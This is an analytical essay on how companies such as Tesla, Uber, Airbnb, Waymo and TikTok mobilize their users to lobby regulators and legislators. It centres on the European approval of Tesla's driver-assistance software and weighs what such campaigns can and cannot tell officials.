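# User campaigns aimed at regulators who decide whether to approve AI systems

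## What regulators decide, and why users write to them

In a post on X on 22 November 2025, which Carscoops quoted, Tesla asked its European drivers to contact the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, and "express your excitement & thank them" for moving towards approval of Tesla's driving software. The RDW thanked those who had already written but urged others not to, because the messages took up its customer service's time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule.

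Tesla's appeal is a case of user mobilization, a company's organized effort to get its users to press officials for a decision it wants. Uber, Airbnb and the robotaxi company Waymo have done the same when a city or an agency was keeping them out of a market. The RDW approved Tesla's software for Dutch roads in April 2026, a first for Europe according to CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands*. The approval is little evidence that the letters worked, since the RDW might have approved the software without them. Anyone who has to make or judge such a decision has to ask how companies mobilize their users and whether this distorts judgment, in the sense of moving a decision away from what the evidence supports.

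### Approvals, rules and laws

An approval decision is an official decision on whether a product may be sold or used, based on evidence about its safety and benefit. In the United States, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs federal agencies, distinguishes such decisions from general rules. The text reproduced by the National Archives defines a rule as an agency statement with future effect, designed to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". An order is the agency's final decision in any other matter, including licensing, and a license includes permits, certificates, approvals and other forms of permission. Permitting one manufacturer's car is therefore licensing, whereas writing a braking standard for all cars is rulemaking. As an exception, the Act counts the approval of future prices as a rule, even when it applies to a single company.

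People who write to a regulator have different standing in different kinds of proceeding. An agency making a rule must, with some exceptions, publish its proposal and invite the public's "data, views, or arguments". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that courts expect the agency to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. Views therefore have a recognized place in rulemaking alongside data, but ACUS expressly declined to address how much weight many identical views should carry. A contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, has argued that agencies should take these mass expressions of preference more seriously.

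Lawmakers have even more latitude, because considering what the public wants is part of their job. Washington, DC, requires a human operator behind the wheel, so Waymo can't run driverless taxis there unless the city council changes the law. On 12 November 2026 a council committee killed a bill that would have done so, as Bash reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (2026). Safety may not have been voters' main concern. Axios's *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) described UC San Diego research in which people worried more about job losses from robotaxis than about safety, and 85% expected unemployment among ride-hailing and delivery drivers. A council member can properly vote on that worry, so ten thousand letters about it are relevant to the decision.

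The RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, each certifying a vehicle or component design. For Tesla's system, called FSD Supervised, its staff made more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. They also compared data from test cars using the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it, according to the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. An owner's enthusiasm has no bearing on these measurements, though an account of the car misreading a particular junction might.

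Even so, an approval decision is partly political. Someone has to set the approval threshold, which is how probable it must be that a product is safe enough before the regulator approves it. Testing cannot determine that threshold, and reasonable people disagree about it. The better time to argue about it is probably while officials are writing the general standard, before they are considering one company's application and hearing from its customers.

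A decision can also move from a technical regulator to politicians. The RDW's approval covers only the Netherlands. To extend it across the European Union, the Dutch government has to apply to the European Commission, and a committee of member states has to vote in favor. *Q&A* (2026), a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, gives 15 December 2026 as a possible date for the vote. Because the governments that vote answer to electorates, a letter that is irrelevant to the RDW may get more attention at a transport ministry, although the question is still whether the car is safe.

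A regulator should not decide whether to approve something by counting supporters and opponents. Paul Wohlfarth, an opponent of a gas pipeline from Ohio to Canada, suspected the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission of doing so. Facing South's *Industry front group that ran McCrory's offshore drilling campaign accused of lawbreaking* (2016) quotes his declaration to the commission, in which he said the case file was likely "being treated as the ballot box" and alleged that somebody was stuffing it.

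### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a product that turns out to do harm (wrongful approval) or by holding back one that would have done good (harmful delay). Refusing such a product counts as an indefinite delay. With the same evidence, a regulator can make one error rarer only by accepting more of the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but gathering it delays the decision.

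The people harmed by a wrongful approval are comparatively easy to find, because a crash involves a particular place, date, vehicle and family. Unsafe use can sometimes draw attention even without a crash. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that footage of the drivers asleep at the wheel led a US congressman to ask the federal road safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The template that became ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* cites similar evidence: two US investigations of the American version of the software, one into cars running red lights and one into the system's failure to warn drivers when its cameras are degraded, and Dutch drivers' footage of cars crossing solid lane lines. This evidence doesn't settle whether the system is more dangerous than an unassisted driver, but it is concrete, and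 an official who signed the approval can expect to see it on the news.

The harm caused by regulatory delay is hard to see. Washington's transport department was due to give the council a study on driverless cars by the fall of 2022. Masley's *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* described the study, by then more than three and a half years late, as the main political obstacle, because the chair of the council's transportation committee would not hold hearings on any bill without it. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, some people in Washington were hurt during those years who would otherwise have been fine. A statistician could estimate how many, but nobody could identify them. The family of a pedestrian hit by a tired driver would blame the driver and have no reason to think about an overdue study.

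An official who expects to be blamed for crashes but not for delay has a reason to wait longer than the evidence warrants. The best argument for user campaigns is that they show officials the people harmed by delay. A campaign that pushed an overcautious regulator towards the evidence would improve the decision, so pressure does not always distort it.

The campaign makes Tesla's customers visible to regulators, but it does little to make the victims of delay visible. A Tesla owner who cannot switch on the software loses convenience, and perhaps money already spent on it. The people who might die from wrongly approving or delaying the software include passengers, cyclists and drivers of other cars, and Tesla has no reason to send them a message. In medicine, by contrast, a patient who writes to ask for a drug may be the person who would die waiting for it.

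### Who is writing, and who asked them to

People often use one name for several practices that send regulators large numbers of comments. One of these, the mass comment campaign, is a set of identical or nearly identical messages to an agency, organized by one sponsor. This definition follows a report by Steven Balla and colleagues, which The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* summarizes. The sponsor doesn't have to be a company enlisting its customers. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, gave Wisconsin residents suggested comments to copy or personalize and links for filing them in two electricity price cases.

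Astroturfing means presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public feeling by hiding the sponsor, inventing the participants, or both. New York's attorney general similarly described masses of messages that create a "false impression of popular support", as quoted in Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Some writers use the term more broadly. The sociologist Edward Walker counts participation as astroturf if someone has orchestrated it to benefit a wealthy patron, and he thinks Uber's open appeals to its riders at least blur the line. Walker has a point that it matters who directs a campaign. But the narrower meaning is more useful to an official, because an appeal that carries the company's name doesn't hide its source, and the official can discount it.

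Campaigns can be sorted by whether their senders are real and whether the sponsor is disclosed. Senders are real if they exist, agreed to the message and understood what it asked for.

| | Sponsor disclosed | Sponsor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Senders real** | Uber riders in New York, 2015 | Airbnb's host clubs |
| **Senders not real** | Petition in Wisconsin electricity cases, 2014 | Broadband industry's comments on net neutrality, 2017 |

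When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on ride-hailing cars, Uber added an app feature named after him that showed no cars and sent riders to a petition. The mayor and council received 17,000 emails, according to Walker, and the city postponed its decision until after a traffic study. Waymo sought riders' help just as openly in Washington, telling "current and future Waymo riders" in an appeal published by a local blog that hearing from them would help encourage policymakers (PoPville, *Bring Waymo to DC in 2026*).

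The hosts who campaigned for Airbnb were real people too, but the company played down its own part. For *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation*, Yates (2021) interviewed 21 former members of Airbnb's public policy staff, who had worked across fourteen countries. They described about 350 to 400 clubs of selected hosts worldwide. Airbnb gave the clubs resources and coaching while maintaining that they were independent. The company's role was only partly hidden, since everybody knew that the hosts used Airbnb. But officials could not see how much the company had shaped the testimony, or that it had kept professional landlords, who account for most of its listings, out of the clubs.

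In Wisconsin, the Consumer Energy Alliance, a Houston group with energy industry funding, gave state regulators a list under its own name of 2,500 customers who it said supported price changes that two electricity companies wanted. Some of those customers told reporters that they opposed the changes and had not realized what the petition meant, Lydersen writes in *Groups seek investigation of Wisconsin rate case petitions*. Utility Dive reported that an administrative law judge rejected the comments.

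The same group sent the letters that troubled Wohlfarth in the pipeline case. Wohlfarth spoke with 14 people who said that they, or the relatives named on the letters, had not signed them. One letter was in the name of a man who had died in 1998. The Alliance called the allegations of fraud "wildly overblown" and explained that it had used automated phone calls. Whoever answered could agree to a letter, which then went out in the listed householder's name, so a letter could name the wrong sender without anyone forging it.

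Both kinds of deception occurred in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission was repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. A broadband industry coalition paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Its contractors were supposed to win people's agreement with prizes such as gift cards, but instead made up responses under real consumers' names. The attorney general reported no evidence that the broadband companies knew. Fake comments came from both sides. Arbel (2021) reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, and 7.7 million of those came from a 19-year-old student who favored keeping the rules and used software to invent the names, as HuffPost described.

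An official may have to decide before knowing whether the people named on the comments sent them, or who paid for the campaign. In 2025 Southern California's air quality board received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, all generated through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to Government Technology. The board dropped the plan. When staff checked with a sample of the supposed senders, at least three knew nothing of the messages, and in February 2026 campaigners who wanted a criminal investigation still did not know who had paid, CleanTechnica (2026) reported.

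The table excludes messages that people would have sent without being asked, because these have no sponsor to disclose. An official reading the mail cannot distinguish them from messages in a campaign with real senders and a hidden sponsor, so concealment does damage even when every sender is sincere. Prompted messages can be sincere too. A Tesla driver who wrote to the RDW because of the post on X may have wanted the software for years. But because Tesla prompted the messages, their number depends partly on how many people it reached.

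### Who approves AI systems now

Vehicle authorities such as the RDW have some of the clearest power to approve or reject an AI product. In California, two agencies share responsibility for approving robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area for Waymo in November 2025, and Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve a matching passenger safety plan. Elsewhere, legislators decide. Axios reported in March 2026 that about half of US states permit self-driving cars, that some other states' laws don't address them, and that city leaders in Boston and Seattle were proposing bans. Medical regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, review AI software that helps diagnose or treat patients.

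Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are released to the public without needing approval. Most of their users have no equivalent of the RDW to write to, though they can write to the lawmakers who would have to create one.

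## How a company turns its users into petitioners

Companies were asking customers for political help long before apps existed. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) describes how American banks issued illegal currencies during financial crises and got depositors to endorse them, and how makers of dietary supplements had consumers press regulators for friendlier rules. A company with an app can do this faster and more cheaply, because it already knows who its customers are and can reach them all in an afternoon.

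### From the customer list to the headline figure

A company recruits from its list of accounts, which limits how many people can write and whose views the messages can express. Everyone on the list has chosen the product, so a taxi driver who loses fares to it isn't asked to write. The company also has detailed information about each user and can approach only those it expects to agree. This raises the response rate but makes the senders less typical even of customers. The company can use location data to find users who live in a wavering official's district. Hearing from local voters matters a good deal to a council member but hardly at all to an engineer testing brakes. Yates writes that most users don't know they have consented to being targeted this way, and that each campaign adds to the data the company holds on them.

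The company then chooses when to ask. Uber's "De Blasio" feature reached New York riders in 2015 as they were trying to get a ride, while the city was still considering its cap. People are more likely to respond when they want a car than a week later, so the timing raises the number of emails. It also makes the emails harder to interpret, because riders were reacting to Uber's depiction of the policy, which they couldn't easily check. The screen showed no cars at all, whereas a cap would have limited their number.

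The form of the prompt affects who answers. A message inside the app reaches people using the product that day and can interrupt what they opened it to do. An email also reaches lapsed customers and people who have never been customers, but it is easy to ignore, so those who act on it have probably thought about it a little more. Waymo had no driverless rides in Washington and addressed its appeal to current and future riders. Some may have used its cars in another city and could describe the experience, while others could say only that they would like to try one.

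The prewritten message probably does the most to increase the number of users who write in, since few people would compose a letter about insurance law while waiting for a ride. It also puts the company's opinions in the user's name. One of Uber's templates, which Wen and colleagues reproduce, urged legislators to support ride-hailing and also argued about how much insurance the state should require. A rider who sent it because she liked cheap rides also took a position on the insurance that might one day pay her medical bills. An official learns from her email that she was willing to press the button, but very little about what she thinks of insurance. Where users can edit the text, an official short of time should read the edits first, because the company didn't write them.

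Software then delivers the message to the right official. People writing on their own have to find out which office makes the decision, who holds it and how to reach them, and many give up along the way. Matching a user's address to a legislator removes that work, which helps people who have an opinion but little time to take part. But the official can no longer infer much from a message about how strongly its sender feels. An official who receives ten thousand messages that each took two taps can't tell whether the senders care as much as a hundred people who each spent an hour on a letter.

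Finally, the company announces how many people took part. It seldom has a reason to add how many saw the prompt and did nothing, and officials have no way to find out whether 10,000 emails came from half the users who saw it or from one in 200. The announced figures can also be rough. When Wen and colleagues tried to count the signatures on Uber's petitions, the petition sites had closed, and newspapers had usually printed only a general figure such as "more than 10,000".

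After the 17,000 emails, New York postponed a cap and did not adopt one until 2018. The delay gave Uber three more years of growth, which mattered a lot to a company expanding that fast, though nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the emails.

### Airbnb's hosts

Airbnb relied less on volume. In 2015 campaigners in San Francisco collected enough signatures for a referendum on Proposition F, which would have limited lets without the owner present to 75 nights a year. Airbnb spent more than $8 million opposing it, according to Yates, and its hired team included eleven full-time campaigners who had worked on Barack Obama's election campaigns. Airbnb said the team made 32,000 phone calls to the city's 6,500 hosts, or about five each. Several hundred hosts came to protests and hearings. Voters rejected the measure. Chris Lehane, Airbnb's head of policy, compared the political power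 of its users to that of the National Rifle Association and announced plans for 100 host clubs in the United States the following year.

Airbnb's head of global public policy told a reporter, in remarks that Wen and colleagues quote, that a company gets only so far by describing its own needs, but officials see how strongly people feel when a resident tells them, "This is how I pay my bills."

Yates's interviewees described searching widely for hosts with "good stories", then meeting them repeatedly, building trust and making requests that gradually became more political and carried more responsibility. Airbnb staff edited and rehearsed the hosts' stories, trained the hosts in politics, organized much of each protest and suggested which policies to ask for. Club members then phoned and wrote to officials, talked to journalists and gave evidence at hearings. Airbnb concentrated the clubs in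 cities where people were calling for stricter rules, and it judged its paid organizers by the campaigns they built.

This method produces far fewer messages than a button in an app, but each is better evidence about the person who sends it. A host who gives up a day to testify at a hearing that her spare room covers the mortgage is probably telling the truth, and council members can question her. But they could hear twenty truthful hosts in a row and still get a false idea of the business they are about to regulate, if they assume those hosts are typical. Yates cites estimates that only about 8% of Airbnb's listings are one room in a single home, while 59% are professional accommodation.

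Yates's evidence comes from former staff, who may be more critical than those who stayed. But several thought the clubs had brought more people into public decisions, and some thought them better than ordinary lobbying. Their account of the clubs' purpose also fits Airbnb's job descriptions and its executives' speeches. Clubs occasionally disagreed with Airbnb or complained about the professional landlords on the site, and staff described those episodes as failures.

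### What Uber's campaigns won and what they cost

Any company that turns its users into petitioners may run the risk that they want things it doesn't. Wen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the period from 2012 to 2019, when Uber and its smaller rival Lyft were seeking US state laws that would let them operate.

Their data cover the 50 states over the eight years, for a total of 400 state-years. For each, they recorded whether the state had legalized ride-hailing and, if so, how many of four passenger protections it imposed: more insurance than the industry had agreed to in a 2015 deal with insurers, fingerprint checks on drivers, an additional commercial license, and a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party. The taxi industry wanted all four, and the ride-hailing companies opposed them. They also identified the years in which the companies asked users to sign a petition to the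 state government. Uber organized all of these campaigns. For comparison, the researchers measured conventional lobbying by the share of a state's registered lobbyists who worked for the ride-hailing companies.

Uber did not choose its states at random, which makes the comparison difficult. If it launched petitions wherever a friendly bill was about to pass, the petitions would seem to work even if they did nothing. The researchers controlled for taxi protests and lobbying, local bans, party control of the state government, population, income and the number of neighboring states that had already legalized. They also used protests by Airbnb hosts as an instrumental variable, meaning one that predicts where campaigns take place but has no other connection to the result. Airbnb and Uber faced government bans at about the same time and wanted the same large cities, but they fought over different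 bills before different committees. The researchers used the host protests and the controls to predict where Uber would run petitions, then added the unpredicted remainder to their main models as a variable, to account for hidden reasons Uber had for campaigning in one state and not another.

User campaigns and lobbying both went with legalization, but they had opposite associations with the rules that came with it:

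| | Chance of legalization | Number of passenger protections |
|---|---|---|
| **User campaign** | More than four times as high | More than 75% higher |
| **One standard deviation more lobbying** | Almost 50% higher | 20% lower |

The pattern held when the researchers compared each state's rules with the taxi regulations in its two largest cities. It also held for each of the four protections separately, though it was weaker for fingerprinting.

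The 75% increase was small in absolute terms, at roughly half a rule per state. By 2019, 49 states had legalized ride-hailing, and between them they had adopted 39 of these protections, fewer than one per state: 14 inspection rules, 10 insurance rules, 10 license rules and 5 fingerprinting rules. Uber would presumably have accepted half a rule in return for a much better chance of operating legally. Still, lobbying seems to have helped with legalization without adding such rules. Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply while it kept adding lobbyists. Wen and colleagues take this as a hint that the company had learned the drawbacks of involving its users, though it may also have had fewer states left to win.

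The number of signatures on a petition predicted neither legalization nor stricter rules, but whether a campaign had taken place predicted both. This is weak evidence because the data on signature counts were poor. If this is right, legislators noticed that riders were being mobilized but paid little attention to how many signed.

Wen and colleagues attribute the double result to the partial overlap between the interests of Uber and its riders. Both wanted the service to be legal, but riders also wanted to get home safely. In a 2016 survey, 76% of them considered measures such as consumer insurance and driver registration essential. Uber opposed strict rules because they raised costs and slowed driver recruitment. A campaign reminds legislators that riders are watching, and legislators can please those riders by both legalizing the service and regulating it strictly.

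The researchers tested four possible explanations for this. Campaigns were more strongly associated with both outcomes where the two parties held similar numbers of seats, which is consistent with legislators thinking about the next election. Where the press had reported more ride-hailing crashes and assaults the year before, campaigns were less strongly associated with legalization and more strongly associated with passenger protection. The evidence weighed against the idea that Uber had accepted strict rules in exchange for legalization, because campaigns were also associated with stricter rules passed after a state had legalized ride-hailing.

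The remaining test compared campaigns by whether users could customize the message. They could in 54% of cases, and only those campaigns were clearly associated with stricter rules. Perhaps riders used the space to ask for safer rides, but the researchers couldn't obtain the messages to check, and they call this evidence suggestive. Even "suggestive" may be too strong, because both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be chance. Some companies seem to have decided anyway to limit what they ask users to discuss. One commentator noted in 2015 that Airbnb regularly asked users to defend its right to operate in their cities but did not invite them to discuss who should pay the taxes.

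Wen and colleagues rightly make no causal claim. Airbnb hosts may have protested in states where app companies were already controversial, and legislatures there might have been quicker both to legalize ride-hailing and to regulate it, whatever Uber did. The study is also poor evidence that a petition would influence an agency whose job is to assess test results, because it covers legislatures, which are entitled to give riders what they want.

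### Waymo in Washington

Waymo wanted a law permitting its service in Washington, D.C., as Uber had in the states. Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025) reported that in December 2025 a bill to allow driverless cars was stuck in a council committee, whose chair, Charles Allen, was waiting for the city's overdue safety study. Early in 2026 Waymo asked its supporters to write to city hall. Masley, who advocates legalizing robotaxis, says 1,500 residents got in touch, or about 0.2% of the city's population.

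Waymo was also paying for conventional lobbying. Axios' *Scoop* listed two retainers of $10,000 a month, one for a firm started by a former council member and one for a lobbyist at the law firm Holland & Knight. It also listed eight current or former Waymo officials registered to lobby. Anyone crediting the letters with later progress would have to separate their effect from that of the lobbying.

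In April, the transport department (DDOT) produced part of what Allen was waiting for. DDOT (2026) described it as a review, without specific recommendations, of how other cities and states regulate automated vehicles. Much of the work dated from the second half of 2024, before Waymo had spread to many more cities, according to a disclaimer quoted in Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer* (2026). The department promised a second report, on legislation and deployment, for the summer.

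By July Allen had written a bill of his own. It capped robotaxi operators at 200 vehicles and charged them 15 cents per mile each vehicle traveled, with the money going to public transport and to rideshare drivers who lost work. Even if the bill passed, nobody could ride in a robotaxi before 2028. In Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer*, Waymo's head of public policy for the eastern states said the company objected to the cap but supported the aim of helping displaced workers.

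As in the ride-hailing case, a legislator was prepared to legalize the service on stricter terms than the company wanted. But Waymo's letter-writers were almost certainly not asking for a limit that would make the cars harder to find. The mileage charge was meant for transit and for drivers, who had organized their own opposition. At the ten-hour hearing on 13 July, rideshare drivers and union leaders warned of falling fares and lost jobs. Waymo answered that it would build two service centers and hire hundreds of people. Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* reported that Allen said witnesses were either "really in support" or "really concerned in opposition".

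The opponents also had an ally in Janeese Lewis George, a council member whom a prominent local union had endorsed for mayor. By October she was the presumptive winner. *JLG*, a post on the local blog PoPville (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), quoted her as calling it "irresponsible" to rush legalization when AI was expected to displace so many workers. The committee killed the bill on 12 November.

The drivers had much more at stake than most of Waymo's supporters in Washington, who were asking for a service they had never had at home and could do without. The drivers were defending their income, and their unions would still be there at the next election. Uber was in a much stronger position in New York in 2015 because its riders already depended on the service and would have noticed a shortage of cars within days.

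### TikTok's calls to Congress

In March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, the company put a prompt in the app urging users to call their representatives. Its American users already had the app, many opened it every day, and they stood to lose it, but the campaign did not stop the bill in the House. A committee approved it 50 to 0 the day the prompt appeared, and the full House passed it within a week by 352 to 65. The campaign "appears to be backfiring", according to a BBC report that Wen and colleagues quote, because callers seemed unsure whom they were calling or why.

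It is hard to know whether the calls did any harm. The bill got through committee without a single vote against it, so it probably had enough support already, in which case the campaign merely failed. Still, the campaign differed from Uber's in two ways.

When a company asks its users to phone officials, the calls show how well those users understand the request. A rider who sends a template email about a cap on cars may be just as confused as a teenager who calls Congress about a foreign ownership bill, but the template hides it. A congressional aide can ask a caller what the bill would do and find out in seconds. Calling also takes more effort than tapping a button, so it should be better evidence of strong feeling.

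The two campaigns also differed in what officials were worried about. In New York the argument was about traffic, and receiving 17,000 emails gave officials no new reason to worry about it. Many supporters of the TikTok bill feared that a company under Chinese control could influence large numbers of Americans through their phones. TikTok then sent its users a political instruction, and congressional offices heard from them within hours, so the campaign itself looked like an example of that danger.

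Wen and colleagues cite TikTok as a case of users "going rogue", but it fits their account poorly because callers who don't know why they are calling aren't making demands of their own. Users and the company agreed on the main issue, that the app should stay available, but their agreement wasn't enough to secure that outcome.

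## Tesla's appeal to owners and the European decisions on its driving software

Tesla aimed its European campaign at vehicle authorities, whose job is to judge test results, whereas Uber, Airbnb, Waymo and TikTok were all trying to influence legislators. The campaign is unusually well documented because Reuters used public-records requests to obtain hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and officials in seven European countries.

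### From Musk's call to the Dutch approval

A few owners were campaigning before Tesla asked them to. In July, Fortune (2025) spoke to Alexander Kristensen, a Swedish owner who was trying to bring the software to Stockholm after the city refused Tesla a permit to test it there. Kristensen argued that waiting was the bigger risk, because people could die every day that regulators withheld approval.

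At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said of the driving software that "we obviously need to get it approved in Europe" and encouraged customers to press regulators, according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Tesla had a commercial reason to hurry, since its European sales fell 27% in 2025 and it charges a monthly subscription for the software.

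The post asking owners to thank the RDW followed on 22 November. In it, Tesla said that the authority had "committed to granting Netherlands National approval in February 2026". Tesla North's *Tesla Wants Owners to Help Push FSD Approval in Europe* (2025) quotes more of the post, in which Tesla said it had demonstrated the software to regulators in almost every EU country and driven more than a million kilometers in internal tests. Tesla also called some European rules "outdated" and said that changing the software to fit them would make it "unsafe and unusable in many cases".

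Carscoops noted that the RDW denied having committed to anything. The RDW had agreed on a schedule for Tesla to show in February that the software met the required standards, and would approve it only if the evidence was convincing. An owner who believed Tesla's version would have seen any later date as a broken promise. When Tesla publicly gave an expected date again in 2026, the RDW replied that it was still analyzing the results and would decide afterwards. It made no decision in February and approved the software on 10 April.

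### What the RDW approved

The software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they can take hold of it again immediately. Sensors check where the driver is looking and whether the driver's hands are free, and a driver who keeps ignoring warnings is temporarily locked out of the system. The RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It also says that the European and American versions are not comparable. If so, American data are weak evidence about the European version, including the crash figures Tesla cites in the software's favor and the investigations critics cite against it.

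European rules allow hands-free systems like Tesla's only on highways, Reuters reported in August 2026 in *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. To use its system in cities, Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which covers new technology that the existing rules don't fit. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), officials have to decide whether such a system is as safe as one that follows the rules. Ford's hands-free motorway system also went through Article 39.

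Besides its own test runs, the RDW used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with the software. It says it checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. After the approval, it required Tesla to report on safety monthly instead of yearly. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with the software, without what the RDW called "relevant incidents".

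That record is mildly reassuring, because a system that crashed all the time would probably have had a worse one. But the RDW did not define "relevant", and Tesla had itself reported three collisions in 7 million kilometers of Dutch driving off the highway, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*. The distance is also far too short to assess the risk of death. The Netherlands has roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometers driven, so ordinary driving would cause about 0.1 deaths over 24 million kilometers, and a system twice as deadly would most likely have caused none either.

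The RDW has not published its test results or explained how it measured safety. In April it called the software "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June only "at least as safe". Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." The RDW says publishing the details would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason why the testing details couldn't be public.

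Even a published comparison with other driver assistance systems would leave out an important alternative, a modern car driven without such a system. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council asked in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) for evidence that the software prevents more crashes than the equipment already required in new EU cars, such as automatic emergency braking. It cited research by American insurers' safety institutes that found little evidence of any such benefit from partial automation.

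ETSC also asked how much more slowly drivers react with their hands off the wheel, how reliably the car notices a phone in someone's hand, and whether the RDW had tested the software at night and in other EU countries. Its last question was about overreliance. US investigators had just concluded that drivers' excessive trust in assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. The overreliance question may be the hardest of ETSC's questions for any test program to answer, because professional testers know they have to pay attention, while an owner may stop paying attention after two months without a problem.

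### How one country's approval spreads

Other EU countries could recognize the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. Seven had done so by early October, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, and in November Italy became the twelfth country to allow the software. Other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation. The twelve approvals are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than twelve separate investigations would be. If the RDW missed a fault, the countries that followed it probably missed it too.

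Approval for the whole EU requires yes votes from at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. The member states' committee discussed the software at two meetings in 2026 without voting. The agenda for its meeting on 15 December is the first to list a possible vote.

Several governments objected to the software. In January a Finnish official, Jukka Juhola, asked colleagues whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote in April that he was "quite surprised" to learn that the software could exceed the speed limit. In July France's transport minister said the country would not approve the system in its current form, because of speeding and weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

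Tesla then changed the product. It had let drivers set the car to go up to 50% over the posted speed limit, and it cut this to 10%. The setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts. Drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers sooner. Tesla also dropped the name Full Self-Driving, which officials thought misleading, in favor of Tesla Assisted Driving.

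Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed EU-wide approval in October, after his ministry agreed with Tesla on the 10% margin. France also backed it on 4 December, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported. France asked for closer monitoring of the software on French roads and for Tesla to act promptly on drivers' feedback.

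If Germany, France and all twelve countries that allow the software vote yes, Tesla will have fourteen votes and need one more. The population condition depends heavily on France, Germany and Italy, which together have nearly half of the EU's people. The text may still change. Jakobi reported on 2 December that, according to a letter from the European Commission, everyone involved still considered further technical changes necessary.

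A rejection would also end the national approvals, after six months according to Jakobi. The RDW had said in November 2025 that the Dutch exemption would survive a lost vote, but later reports contradict this. In 2025 Tesla owners were asking for something they had never had, like Waymo's supporters in Washington. By December 2026 tens of thousands of them were using the software and would lose it if the vote failed, which made them more like Uber's riders in New York.

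### What the owners' emails changed

Regulators in several countries complained to each other or to Tesla about the volume of email from its enthusiasts. Stein-Helge Mundal, an official at Norway's road authority, complained within days of Musk's speech that regulators would have to put a lot of work into answering "misled consumers". Tesla's policy manager for Europe, Ivan Komusanac, apologized to Mundal and told him that regulators elsewhere had complained too. "Such emails are usually not helpful for the approval process," Komusanac wrote.

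Komusanac was trying to placate an annoyed official, so the sentence may be more polite than candid. Still, it contradicts what Musk was telling customers, and it comes from the person who had to deal with the regulators afterwards. Some of the effort was also misdirected, because Norway is not in the EU and has no vote on the committee.

The emails contained little that officials could use. One Norwegian owner warned that refusing approval could lead to deaths the technology would have prevented. Another wrote that the technology could cut accidents by up to 90%. Several cited Tesla's safety report, and Mundal answered that Tesla's figures "are self-produced" and hard to reconcile with official accident statistics. Repeating a figure from that report adds no evidence for it, however many owners do so. France has asked Tesla to act on drivers' feedback, which could be more useful if it describes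 particular mistakes.

The records show that the emails took up officials' time and irritated some of them. Reuters has reported no case of an official dropping a test, changing a standard or switching a vote because of the emails. The emails cannot explain the Dutch timetable either, because the RDW and Tesla had agreed on it before Tesla asked owners to express their thanks for it.

But officials don't usually write down that the volume of emails worried them, and the emails that Reuters obtained were mostly written by regulators. Ministers may respond differently. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Bilger said he wanted Tesla drivers to enjoy "the benefits of assisted driving" throughout the EU as soon as possible. His wording shows that he had owners in mind, whether or not any of them had written to him.

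### What direct pressure changed

Tesla's private dealings with the RDW, which began a year before the appeal to owners, had clearer effects. In November 2024 a Tesla employee urged the RDW to begin vehicle tests by the end of the month. The employee called this "mission critical" for Tesla's leaders, who would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether it met the deadline. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes what followed.

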